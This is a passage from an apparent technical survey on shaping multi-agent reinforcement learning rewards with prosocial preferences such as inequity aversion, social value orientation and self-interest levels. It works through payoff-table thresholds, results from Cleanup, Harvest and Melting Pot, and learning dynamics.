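In Game B with b = 0.5, T′ is 2.5, so an agent gains 0.5 by cooperating with a cooperator. If a = 0, it loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, and p\* is 1/1.5, or 2/3. If a = 1, S′ drops to −5, the loss grows to 6, and p\* rises to 6/6.5, or about 0.92, so the agent prefers to cooperate only if it is nearly certain that its partner will cooperate.

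| Game | Prosocial weight, w = 0.5 | b = 0.5, a = 0 | b = 0.5, a = 0.5 | b = 0.5, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| B | Cooperation pays at any belief | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| C | Cooperation pays at any belief | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Raising b lowers the critical belief p\*, but with a = 0 and b close to 1, p\* falls only to about 0.42 in Game A and 0.25 in the other two. Raising a increases p\* in these games. It can be useful only where agents can act on their resentment, for example by imposing a fine.

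Groups are more fragile still. Take the linear public-goods game with five agents and a multiplier of 3, and give each agent one point to contribute or withhold. Contributing costs the agent 0.4 on balance. Unlike under a prosocial weight, the agent's decision now depends on how many others contribute. If q is the share of the others who withhold, contributing pays when

b(1 − q) − aq ≥ 0.4

With b = 0.6 and a = 0, an agent keeps contributing if one of the four others withholds, but not if two do. With a = 0.6 as well, one withholder makes everyone else stop. Fehr and Schmidt reached the same general result, that under some conditions a single selfish player can reduce contributions to zero even when everyone else cares a lot about equity.

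### Two formulas called social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) represents an agent's preference as an angle, with its own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° weights both rewards equally, 90° is purely altruistic, and a negative angle is competitive. Researchers have used two methods to turn the angle into a shaped reward, and the two methods produce different games.

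Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the angle to set two weights:

shaped reward = cos θ × own raw reward + sin θ × others' average raw reward

Social value orientation expresses a prosocial weight w as an angle θ, with tan θ = w / (1 − w). The greed and fear thresholds are about 8° and 59° in Game A, 34° and 14° in Game B, and 18° for both in Game C. Everything that holds for a prosocial weight also holds for the angle, including that Game B becomes a game of chicken over part of the range.

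*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* treats the angle as a target instead. The actual reward angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and the agent pays a penalty for missing its target:

shaped reward = own raw reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|

(The paper writes w for the strength of the penalty, but k avoids confusion with the prosocial weight.)

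With a target of 45°, an agent is penalized for inequality in either direction but not for equal rewards. In Game B, an exploiter who gets 5 points while its victim gets 0 has an angle of 0°, and the victim has one of 90°. Both angles are 45°, or about 0.785 radians, from the target. If k is 3.2, each agent loses about 2.5 points, as it would under inequity aversion with a and b both at 0.5. This turns Game B into an assurance game with a critical belief of about 0.88. McKee and colleagues also compare their 45° agents to earlier inequity-averse ones.

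The resemblance is limited because the angle depends on the ratio between rewards, while inequity aversion depends on their difference. Two agents with 5 and 0 points are each 45° from the target angle, and so are two agents with 1 and 0. Two agents with 105 and 100 points are only 1.4° from it, although they have the same 5-point gap as the first pair.

Negative rewards cause a worse problem. An agent with 3 points whose partner has −3 gets an angle of −45°, and so does an agent with −3 whose partner has 3. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that the formula gives both agents the same angle even though the first has acted selfishly and the second very altruistically. Game A has this problem because it has a payoff of −2. Adding a constant to every payoff removes the negative numbers but also changes every ratio, so the designer would have to choose k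 again.

A target of 90° has different effects from one of 45°. In Game B, only an exploited agent hits a 90° target. Agents with equal rewards miss it by 45°, and an exploiter misses it by 90°. As k rises, the game becomes chicken at about 1.3 and cooperation becomes dominant at about 2.5, much as under a prosocial weight. Above about 3.8, each agent would rather be exploited than share the gains of mutual cooperation, so both cooperate while each would prefer the other to defect.

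### Rewards that arrive at different times

In a payoff table, both agents get their rewards together. In a simulated world, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and the other at step 11. They are unequal at step 10 even though they are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by comparing running scores that fade:

smoothed reward now = γλ × smoothed reward one step ago + raw reward now

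Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and λ is a second factor that the designer chooses. If their product is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the score at once, and about 0.35 of that remains ten steps later. The penalties use the smoothed scores, but the agent's own reward enters the formula unsmoothed. Target-angle SVO also needs smoothing, and McKee and colleagues used it. Smoothing is unnecessary with a linear weight because, apart from discounting, a weighted sum of rewards is the same whatever order the rewards arrive in, so Madhushani and colleagues left it out.

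Smoothing also makes coefficients hard to compare, so a designer cannot carry a value of b over from a payoff table to a sequential game. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. That b is well below the thresholds of 0.125 to 0.4 for the payoff tables, but in a sequential game the penalty applies at every step until the agent's lead has faded. If γλ were 0.95, a lead of one apple would count 20 times over in total, and a b of 0.05 per step would take a full point off the agent's reward.

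### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. They tested aversion to being ahead, which they compare with guilt, separately from aversion to being behind, which they compare with envy. In both games, an agent could also fine another with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Selfish agents did not find good outcomes in either game.

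Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had it, two cleaned consistently and the group's total reward was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since that grows apples for the others, and it learns this quickly by trial and error. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Whether one apple matters there depends on a constantly changing layout, so guilt was a noisy signal.

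Envy, by contrast, did nothing for Cleanup, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, it produced a much larger improvement than guilt did, because agents that had fallen behind fined the ones that were overharvesting until overharvesting was no longer worthwhile. Even slight envy is enough to motivate a fine, because an agent gives up only 1 point to take 50 from another. By Fehr and Schmidt's two-agent formula, an envy weight a of only about 0.02 is enough when the other agent is far ahead.

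One envious agent among five was enough to make Harvest sustainable, but guilt worked in Cleanup only when nearly the whole group had it. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". Judging by the public-goods arithmetic, this is probably because an agent's guilt depends on how many cooperators it is ahead of, and each defector reduces that number. With envy, the agents in Harvest ate far more apples than before, but fines cancelled out a huge part of the gain.

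In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, so that agents felt guilt or envy some time after the inequality arose, and the benefit disappeared in both worlds. The penalties were evidently doing more than changing which outcomes the agents preferred. They also signalled a problem long before the ground went bare. A prosocial weight gives no such warning in Harvest, because it passes on the others' losses only when those losses occur.

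The paper's theoretical argument for guilt omits a condition. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns less, c. If guilt is measured against the group's average, it lowers the defector's payoff in proportion to the share of the group that cooperates. The authors conclude that any positive amount of guilt gives cooperation the higher payoff at some levels of cooperation. On their own equations, this happens only where the guilt coefficient times the cooperating share exceeds 1, so the coefficient must be above 1. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values for people. Smoothing probably has the effect of a coefficient above 1 here, because it penalizes the agent repeatedly for the same lead over the group.

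The results come from a 2018 learning algorithm, but they are still useful for choosing between guilt and envy. Guilt suits tasks in which somebody has to contribute, and envy suits tasks in which agents have to hold back and can punish those who do not.

### Mixing preferences in a population

So far, all agents with a preference have shared the same one. McKee and colleagues tested whether varying the preference within a population helps. They trained populations of 30 agents with target-angle SVO, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. Twelve populations per game were uniform, with all agents sharing one angle (0°, 45° or 90°). Another eighty were mixed, with angles drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75°. The table gives the average total reward, with equality in brackets (1 means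 every agent earned the same).

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned a high total reward, but most of it went to a few agents, and the total alone would not show this. Each agent wanted the others to have the reward, but some had to collect the apples, so most agents did the public-spirited work and a minority specialised in collecting. This resembles Game B with a 90° target and a large k, where each agent would rather be the one that gives.

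McKee and colleagues compared median rewards because a few agents with very high rewards cannot inflate the median. Mixed populations had the higher median in both HarvestPatch (27.8 against 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 against 4.2). They conclude that diversity produces agents with more general skills.

That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. There were no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in average angle as well as variety. At 45°, the only average both kinds share, mixing made little difference to the total in either game. Among mixed populations with a high average angle, more variety went with a higher median in HarvestPatch (p = 0.03), but the same test was not significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30). The results support a high but not extreme angle more clearly than they support variety.

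45° agents failed completely in Cleanup, although the guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues succeeded. Part of the reason may be that a 45° target penalises falling behind as well as getting ahead, and the first agent to go off and clean falls behind. If nobody cleans, everyone is equal because everyone earns nothing. The training set-ups also differed, and McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing populations of altruists, so that strength may have been wrong for the 45° agents.

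They then looked more closely at one successful mixed population in each game, with an average angle of 75°. Agents with higher angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and tended to set off for the river while there were still apples to eat.

Madhushani and colleagues instead used variety to train an agent that could cope with unfamiliar partners. They first trained four agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° with the linear formula. The agents played two-player games in which they walked around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and their mix of tokens determined the payoff. The researchers then froze these four agents and trained a fifth, selfish agent to do as well as possible against them. They tested the fifth agent on partners it had not trained with, including unconditional cooperators, unconditional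 defectors and tit-for-tat players, who copy their partner's last move.

In the stag hunt, the fifth agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has Game B's payoffs, it learned to defect against everyone. In Game B, defection is dominant for agents with angles of −15° and 0°, and cooperation is dominant for those with angles of 60° and 75°, which are well above the 34° threshold. So none of the four partners had a reason to respond to its partner's actions, and a selfish agent does best against such partners by always defecting. Inequity-averse partners might have taught the fifth agent more, because they would have had a reason to respond in an assurance game, but Madhushani and colleagues did not test this.

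Even where the method worked, the gain was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fifth agent scored 0.876 with strangers in the stag hunt, against 0.856 for an agent trained on selfish partners. It scored lower than that agent in chicken (0.696 against 0.745) and in the prisoner's dilemma (0.738 against 0.777). Each score is an average over three training runs.

### Drawing preferences at random

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) got agents to respond to their partners in a prisoner's dilemma. At the start of every training episode, the method splits the agents into random groups and draws random weights for how much each agent values the others in its group. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights and knows how noisy that version is. An agent that cannot tell whether its partner values its reward has to watch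 what the partner does.

The weights apply only during training. In the tests, Baker set them to zero and gave the agents this information, so purely selfish agents played the game with its original payoffs.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, agents trained without social preferences always defected. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Both findings are averages over ten training runs. The uncertainty mattered. When every agent received the same noisy information, they returned to mutual defection. When agents in a group shared all rewards equally and knew it, they never learned to reciprocate.

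The results probably differ from those of the previous experiment because Baker's agents all learned together, so a partner could learn to punish. Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish learner with partners that never changed.

The method did less well in harder settings. In a three-agent version where agents could watch each other play, some learned to treat others according to their record, but, in Baker's words, "by no means perfectly". In *Oasis*, a simulated physical world with enough food for two of its three agents, the trained agents earned more and died less often than selfish ones. They did so by forming pairs that shut out the third agent, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker rightly counts this as progress in team formation, but it is not what most designers hope for from a prosocial method. Training also took many episodes, about 3.8 million for every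 1,000 iterations. In Cleanup and Harvest, the agents reached high total rewards, but the added uncertainty made no difference.

### What speaks for each

A prosocial weight (or the linear form of SVO) is the natural default when one designer trains all the agents. It is the simplest option to analyse, and it can remove the bad equilibrium in games like B and C. It is a poor choice where the weight might fall in a range that turns the game into chicken, or where agents will meet selfish partners that can exploit them.

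In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, inequity aversion avoids both problems, but it leaves a coordination problem at every value of b. Starting with guilt alone is sensible, adding envy only where agents can punish and the group can bear the fines.

*Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022) considers a related preference, "conditional efficiency", as one possible description of people. An agent with this preference counts the partner's payoff as well as its own if it believes the partner will cooperate, and only its own otherwise. Like guilt without envy, this preference turns any of the three running games into an assurance game above the greed threshold and leaves the victim's payoff unchanged.

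Designers who want agents to behave like people have some evidence in favor of inequity aversion. Schneider and Shields note that when mutual cooperation pays both players the same, a concern for the total and a concern for equality predict the same ranking of cooperation rates across games, so they also tested unequal payoffs. Players who would earn $4 from mutual cooperation cooperated more when their partner would also earn $4 than when their partner would earn $6, even though the total was larger in the second case. However, players who would earn the larger share behaved more as if they cared about the total, so no single formula fit everyone.

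Target-angle SVO makes it easy to give a population a spread of preferences, but it requires rewards to stay positive, and its penalty weakens as both reward totals grow. Random preferences are worth considering when agents will interact with strangers whose motives they do not know, if the designer has the resources for the training.

The preferences also differ in what an agent has to know about the others. This hardly matters in a payoff table. Fehr and Schmidt note that players who know the payoffs can work out what any pair of actions would pay, so they do not have to see each other's earnings. In a simulated world, a linear weight requires the others' average reward only during training, when the designer's software can add it to the reward signal. Inequity aversion and target-angle SVO depend on who is ahead at each moment, and Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other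 agent's smoothed reward at every step, which few real systems would provide.

Demir and colleagues offer a way around this, as part of a wider revision meant to stop both preferences from working badly when agents are unequal. Each agent keeps an estimate of how well every other agent is doing. It directly updates its estimates for the agents it can see, and for the rest it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. Demir and colleagues report that this local version performs as well as one with full access. It still relies on agents to report accurately on themselves and others, which is a reasonable assumption if one designer controls them all, but much less so if some belong to someone else.

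## Setting the strength of the preference when there is no payoff table

A designer who knows the four payoffs can calculate a greed threshold with one line of arithmetic. In Cleanup or Harvest, nobody knows the payoffs beforehand because what cooperation earns depends on what cooperating agents have learned to do, so the designer has to train some agents and measure the results. One option is to plot the measured payoffs and read greed and fear off the graph. Another is to ignore the payoffs and keep raising the prosocial weight until the group's reward stops improving. The second option takes far more computation, but it directly tests whether the group's reward improves, which is the result the designer wants.

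### Drawing the game

The usual drawing is a Schelling diagram, which goes back to *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973). It applies to a group of any size in which every agent faces the same choice between two options. The horizontal axis shows how many of an agent's co-players cooperate. One curve shows the agent's payoff if it cooperates, and the other shows its payoff if it defects.

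Let Rc(k) be a cooperator's average reward in a group with k cooperators, and Rd(k) a defector's. When k of the others cooperate, the agent compares Rc(k + 1) with Rd(k), because its own cooperation would raise the number of cooperators to k + 1.

With two agents, the diagram contains the same four numbers as a payoff table: S and P at the left end, where the other agent defects, and R and T at the right. In a larger group, a higher curve for defectors indicates fear at the left end and greed at the right. If defectors earn more everywhere, the game is shaped like a prisoner's dilemma. If they earn more only at the left, it is an assurance game, and an agent does better to cooperate only when enough others do. For example, in the rowing game of *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021), a stag hunt for six agents, an agent does better to paddle properly when three others are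 doing so. In Chicken, defectors earn more only at the right. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) plots this pattern for agents clearing snowdrifts, where an agent does better to clear the snow if nobody else will, and otherwise to leave it to the others.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* also uses the curves to find the minimum viable coalition, which is the smallest number of cooperators at which each one earns more than if everyone defected.

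To produce the curves, researchers train some policies that cooperate and some that defect, freeze them, and run many games with every mixture, from no cooperators to all cooperators. The hard part is deciding what counts as cooperating. Cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so Leibo and colleagues set two cut-offs on a measure such as aggressiveness and excluded the policies in between. Hughes and colleagues altered the environment to force the behaviour they wanted. In the rowing study, agents gained an extra 5 points for rowing in their assigned way and lost 5 for rowing the other way.

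In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules and had the language model GPT-6-Luna play all five agents. The prompt told some agents to care about the whole group (cooperators) and others to care only about their own score (defectors). In Harvest, defectors earned more than cooperators in every mix of the two, so both greed and fear were present. Cleanup had greed but no fear, because apples grow only if someone cleans, and a lone cleaner earned more than an agent in a group where nobody had cooperative instructions. This is the payoff pattern of chicken, where only the greed threshold matters.

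A diagram can also give a rough weight. Suppose that switching from defecting to cooperating costs an agent c and raises the others' average reward by g. An agent with weight w on that average gains by switching when

w ≥ c / (c + g)

With two agents, this reproduces the greed threshold when the partner cooperates and the fear threshold when it defects. In a group of seven, suppose an agent loses 10 apples by switching but raises the group's total by 20. The other six then gain 30 between them, or 5 each, and the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. The designer should repeat this calculation for every number of cooperators, since the threshold can change with that number.

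This calculation compares only two fixed kinds of policy, but a learning agent may find a third, such as defecting slightly less often. The diagram also assumes that the agents are interchangeable. When they are not, Demir and colleagues draw a separate pair of curves for each agent, and a single weight may be too weak for one agent and needlessly strong for another.

### Finding the weight by training

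Willis and colleagues count a group as fully cooperating if it earns as much as a group trained to maximise the total reward, so they don't have to define cooperation in advance. Their self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still earns that much. As in the payoff tables, a share s corresponds to a prosocial weight of 1 − s.

They tested the method on three worlds from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent environments. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are seven-agent versions of the games described earlier. The third, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents.

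The researchers first train one agent alone, which learns how the world works without any conflict of interest. They then add agents one at a time, and the agents do not share rewards. Each agent has its own neural network, so different agents can learn different roles. In Clean Up, the researchers scale the growth of apples and pollution to the number of agents, because at the normal rate the river fills with pollution faster than a single agent can clean it.

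In Clean Up, total reward rose steadily with the number of agents, as expected from the scaling. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but total reward collapsed in groups of five or more. An agent that overharvests keeps the whole apple but bears only part of the later loss, and that part shrinks as the group grows.

Once the group is complete, the researchers lower the share in steps. They set the steps by how much an agent values its own apple relative to another agent's, starting at 20 to 1 and ending at 1 to 1, which is a team reward. Each step continues training from the previous step's policies. Every training stage lasts 9,000 episodes, or 18 million environment steps. A run with seven agents has 16 stages, or 288 million environment steps, and the researchers do five runs with different random seeds.

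At the end they find the share with the highest average group reward and use it as the control in a one-sided Dunnett's test, which compares each of the other shares with it. They reject a share as worse if its p-value is below 0.1, and their estimate is the largest share they cannot reject. The table gives the average group reward near the estimates, with the p-value in brackets.

| Share kept, s | Own apple against one other agent's | Prosocial weight, w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
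|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 to 1 | 0.54 | 208 (0.01) | – |
| 0.33 | 3 to 1 | 0.67 | 295 (0.01) | 3,646 (0.00) |
| 0.29 | 5 to 2 | 0.71 | 540 (best) | 4,173 (0.06) |
| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 0.75 | 510 (0.17) | 4,613 (best) |
| 0.22 | 5 to 3 | 0.78 | 524 (0.27) | 4,289 (0.20) |
| 0.18 | 4 to 3 | 0.82 | – | 4,313 (0.17) |

The self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. These are ranges because Willis and colleagues did not test any values between the two ends of each range.

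The Commons Harvest estimate seems reliable, at least for this learning algorithm. When the share drops from 0.33 to 0.29, group reward nearly doubles and the standard deviation across runs falls from 171 to 45, probably because some runs were still stuck at 0.33 and none were at 0.29.

Clean Up is less clear-cut. At 0.29 the group earns 90% of the best total, and the test would not have rejected 0.29 at the more common cut-off of 0.05, which would have moved the estimate up a step. More generally, choosing the largest share that is "not statistically worse" tends to give a weaker preference when the experiment is small, because a test with few runs misses real differences. The cut-off of 0.1 only partly offsets this.

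The gradual rise in Clean Up is to be expected if agents can cooperate partially. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a public-goods game in which the first part of each contribution is more productive than the rest. If there are five agents, and the pot triples the first part and doubles the remainder, agents that keep between 2/5 and 3/5 of their reward contribute only the first part, and agents that keep less than 2/5 contribute everything. The game therefore has two thresholds, and a designer who can accept partial cooperation only needs agents to keep less than 3/5.

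Training continues from step to step, so the agents at 0.29 had already practised at four higher shares. Some of their improvement may come from this extra practice, a weakness in the design that more runs would not fix.

### Why the starting policies matter

Willis and colleagues begin the sharing stage with selfish policies because they want evidence that learning can settle only on cooperation, and selfish policies should be about as far from cooperation as a group can start. If agents that start there stop behaving selfishly, the designer can be fairly confident that agents with other starting policies would too.

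They then repeated the training from a more neutral start, with agents that had learned the environment without ever meeting another agent. These groups did not reach cooperation without sharing rewards, but they did at the estimated self-interest level and with a team reward. Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated range also reached cooperation, but more slowly.

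The payoff tables suggest why. In Game A at a weight of 0.25, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so agents that start out defecting will tend to keep defecting, while agents without settled habits could end up doing either. If agents that start out selfish learn to cooperate, that is therefore evidence that cooperation is close to dominant, which is the stricter meaning of "resolved". If agents learn to cooperate from a neutral start, that shows only that cooperation is stable and that these agents happened to reach it.

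Willis and colleagues recommend the stricter figure because a group with a weaker preference may still settle into the selfish equilibrium. This is sensible when agents will keep learning after deployment or have already learned bad habits. A designer who controls the starting policies and can discard failed runs could reasonably try a weaker preference first.

### Low rewards without a dilemma

In Externality Mushrooms, sharing did not help, and group reward fell slightly as the agents kept less of their own reward. The world had looked like a dilemma because a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among everyone, so with five agents the eater gets only 0.4. A blue one gives 3 points split among everyone except the eater.

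The Schelling diagram showed that agents generally earned more by following the cooperative policies. It also showed that the group's total was highest when one agent defected, which breaks Willis and colleagues' rule that every switch to cooperation must raise the total. Cooperating benefits the agent itself because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms gets less at first but benefits later when others eat the green ones that have spread, so even a purely selfish agent should eat them.

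Agents that began training in the full group never learned to eat green mushrooms, because the benefit arrived too many steps after the choice. They ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and received low rewards. Agents that started alone learned to eat green mushrooms while each one still gave them the full 2 points, and they kept doing so as the group grew. Neither set of agents gave any weight to the others' rewards. Changing the order of training fixed the low rewards, so a designer who had raised the prosocial weight instead would have been wrong to blame them on a lack of prosocial preference.

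### Aligned agents that still get in each other's way

Even in a real dilemma, aligning the agents does not guarantee a high total reward. At the last step in Commons Harvest, each agent kept 1/7 of its reward, so all seven were maximising the same number. Together they still earned less than one agent had earned alone. Willis and colleagues note that all seven would have been better off if one had followed the policy it learned by itself while the other six stayed inactive in an empty corner.

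No agent had a motive to overharvest by then, so greed cannot explain the shortfall. The proposed explanation is that agents that learn independently are difficult to coordinate. One agent's restraint achieves little if another empties the patch. Putting more weight on others' rewards could not have helped, because the agents already gave everyone's rewards equal weight.

Training one agent alone is therefore a useful control that takes little compute. If the lone agent does badly, the task itself is too hard to learn. If it does well and an aligned group does worse, the problem is coordination. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, had found the same contrast with selfish learners in an early version of Harvest. Their lone agent learned to harvest almost optimally, but agents in a group became so good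 at picking apples that they collected less than half of what they had collected when acting at random.

Later in training the group's total recovered because the agents had learned to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, a violent form of the empty corner that left fewer of them picking. A designer who looked only at the total could have mistaken this for restraint.

### The cost of caring too much

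A weight that is too low leaves the dilemma in place. Rewarding every agent with the team's total avoids this. The main drawback is the credit assignment problem, which is that when the total goes up, an agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions helped.

An agent's reward signal quickly gets noisier as the agent keeps less of its own reward. Suppose seven agents earn rewards that vary independently and by the same amount. If each keeps 0.29 of its reward and the rest is split equally among the others, about half of the variance in its shaped reward comes from the other six. With a team reward, six-sevenths does. Rewards in these worlds are not independent, since all the agents depend on the same apples, but each agent still has to separate the effect of its own choices from the effects of everyone else's.

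One possible result is an idle agent, which the literature calls "lazy". According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this can happen when one agent learns something useful first. When a second agent then explores, its clumsy attempts disrupt the first and lower their shared reward, so the second learns to stay out of the way. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) adds that a shared reward gives idle agents more than they contribute and diligent agents less, which weakens the pressure on idle agents to improve. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that idle agents remain a problem, including when researchers train language models together.

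This idleness differs from free-riding, in which an agent gains at the others' expense. A higher prosocial weight discourages free-riding but may worsen idleness, because an idle agent with a team reward has learned that doing nothing is the safest way to help the group. An agent's own score is also a poor test for idleness. In Clean Up, one agent picked no apples but did essential work as a full-time cleaner.

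Although sharing rewards can make learning harder, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) argues that under some conditions a team's reward can guide learning, because the signal grows stronger as teammates learn to earn more.

It is still uncertain how much an excessive weight harms performance. In Willis and colleagues' runs from a neutral start, groups at the self-interest level did better than groups with a team reward in both dilemmas. The researchers suggest that easier credit assignment is the reason, but they did not test this separately. In the main experiment, one Clean Up run became unstable at very low shares, but the shares just below the best one did not score significantly worse. The evidence favours stopping near the threshold, though overshooting it by a step or two did little damage.

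### A weight of 100, set by hand

Roesch and colleagues tried to apply the selfishness level to simulated worlds more directly. For two agents, they calculate the level in every critical state, meaning every situation in which the agents' expected future rewards form a social dilemma. They then take the largest value as the selfishness level of the whole world.

They call this a conservative view. If a multiple of the group's total is high enough to make the best outcome an equilibrium, any larger multiple is too, so the multiple needed in the worst state is enough for all the others. Suppose a world has nine critical states with Game C's payoffs and one with Game B's. The selfishness level is 1/2 in each of the nine and 2 in the tenth, so the level for the whole world is 2, even if agents hardly ever reach the tenth state. That corresponds to a prosocial weight of 0.4, whereas the nine states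 alone would need only 0.25.

However, the rule guards only against greed, so even the weight calculated for the worst state can leave agents in an assurance game. It also doesn't account for how a higher weight affects learning.

Roesch and colleagues found the worst-state figure too complex to compute for Cleanup and Harvest, so they set the multiple by hand. A value of 100 noticeably raised group reward in both games, averaged over five runs. Each agent's reward was then its own reward plus 100 times the group's total. This is nearly the same as a team reward, because an apple counted 101 if the agent picked it and 100 if anyone else did.

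On the same scale, Willis and colleagues' estimates correspond to multiples of about 0.67 in Commons Harvest and 1 in Clean Up. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different versions of the games and Roesch and colleagues trained all their agents with one shared network. Still, 100 is probably far more than these dilemmas require. It is less extreme than it looks, since no multiple can make an agent value another's apple above its own. But it also makes every reward about a hundred times larger, which can itself affect learning unless the software rescales rewards. The runs show that strong concern for the group can help in both games, but not how little would have been enough.

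### Letting the strength adapt

All these methods produce one fixed number that applies to every partner. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, let the number change during play. Their agents, called LASE, give part of their reward to others, and the size of each gift depends on how helpful the recipient has just been.

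To decide how much reward to give its partner, an agent estimates the future reward it can expect given what the partner actually did. It subtracts the average reward it would have expected based on its prediction of the partner's behavior. It divides the difference by the gap between the rewards it would expect from the partner's best and worst possible actions. If the result is negative, the partner gets nothing. The gifts come out of the agent's own reward, so they strengthen the partner's motive to help without changing the group's total.

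Suppose a partner's cooperation is worth 10 to an agent and its defection is worth 2. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely, it expects 6, so when the partner cooperates, the agent gives away (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or half, of its reward. If it is 90% sure of cooperation, it expects 9.2 and gives away only a tenth. With two possible actions, the share it gives away after cooperation always equals the probability it had assigned to defection.

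This protects the agent from exploitation, because a defector gets nothing, but it also makes the reward for cooperating shrink as cooperation becomes expected. That may be why, in Kong and colleagues' analysis of repeated games, LASE agents cooperated fully in stag hunts but settled on cooperating more than half the time, but not always, in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where greed remains.

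*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) adjusts the gradients, the directions in which training changes a policy, when an agent's own objective conflicts with the group's. One of its tests was a four-agent version of Cleanup in which two agents always start beside the orchard and two beside the waste, so fairness and efficiency conflict more than usual. An earlier method called AgA struggled to learn in this test and failed to balance the two objectives.

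An adaptive method such as LASE saves the designer from searching for a single weight, but it depends on good predictions of each partner's behaviour. LASE has to learn these predictions from partial observations, and any error in them directly changes the gift. If something goes wrong with a fixed weight, the designer at least knows which preference the agents had.

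## Getting agents to the cooperative equilibrium once it exists

A prosocial weight of 0.2 turns Game A into an assurance game, where mutual cooperation is stable, but two agents that learn to play it will probably still end up defecting. At this weight, each agent cooperates only if it is very confident that the other will. Making cooperation likely takes a much larger weight.

The confidence an agent needs is the critical belief, p\*. It is the probability p of the partner cooperating at which cooperation, worth pR + (1 − p)S′ on average, pays as much as defection, worth pT′ + (1 − p)P. With a prosocial weight,

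p\* = (P − S − w(T − S)) / (R + P − T − S)

For Game A this is

p\* = (5 − 8w) / 4

p\* falls linearly as w rises. It is 1 at the greed threshold (w = 0.125), where an agent cooperates only if it is certain that the other will. It drops to 0.85 at w = 0.2, 0.5 at w = 0.375 and 0.25 at w = 0.5. It reaches zero at the fear threshold (w = 0.625), and from there up an agent cooperates whatever it expects the other to do.

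### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

Suppose each agent starts with a belief about how likely the other is to cooperate, chooses the best reply to that belief, and raises or lowers it after seeing what the other did. If both beliefs start above p\*, both agents cooperate, both beliefs rise, and the pair settles on cooperation. If both start below p\*, both agents defect, both beliefs fall, and the pair settles on defection. If the beliefs start on opposite sides of p\*, the outcome depends on how quickly each agent learns. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting beliefs that lead to it.

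The same boundary applies to reinforcement learners, although they do not usually hold explicit beliefs. Policy-gradient learning repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that increases expected reward. In a two-action game, an agent that learns this way becomes more cooperative exactly when its partner's current rate of cooperation is above p\*.

The table shows what this means for Game A if each agent's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of its partner's.

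| w | p\* | Both start above p\* | Both start below p\* | One on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 2% | 72% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% | 6% | 38% |

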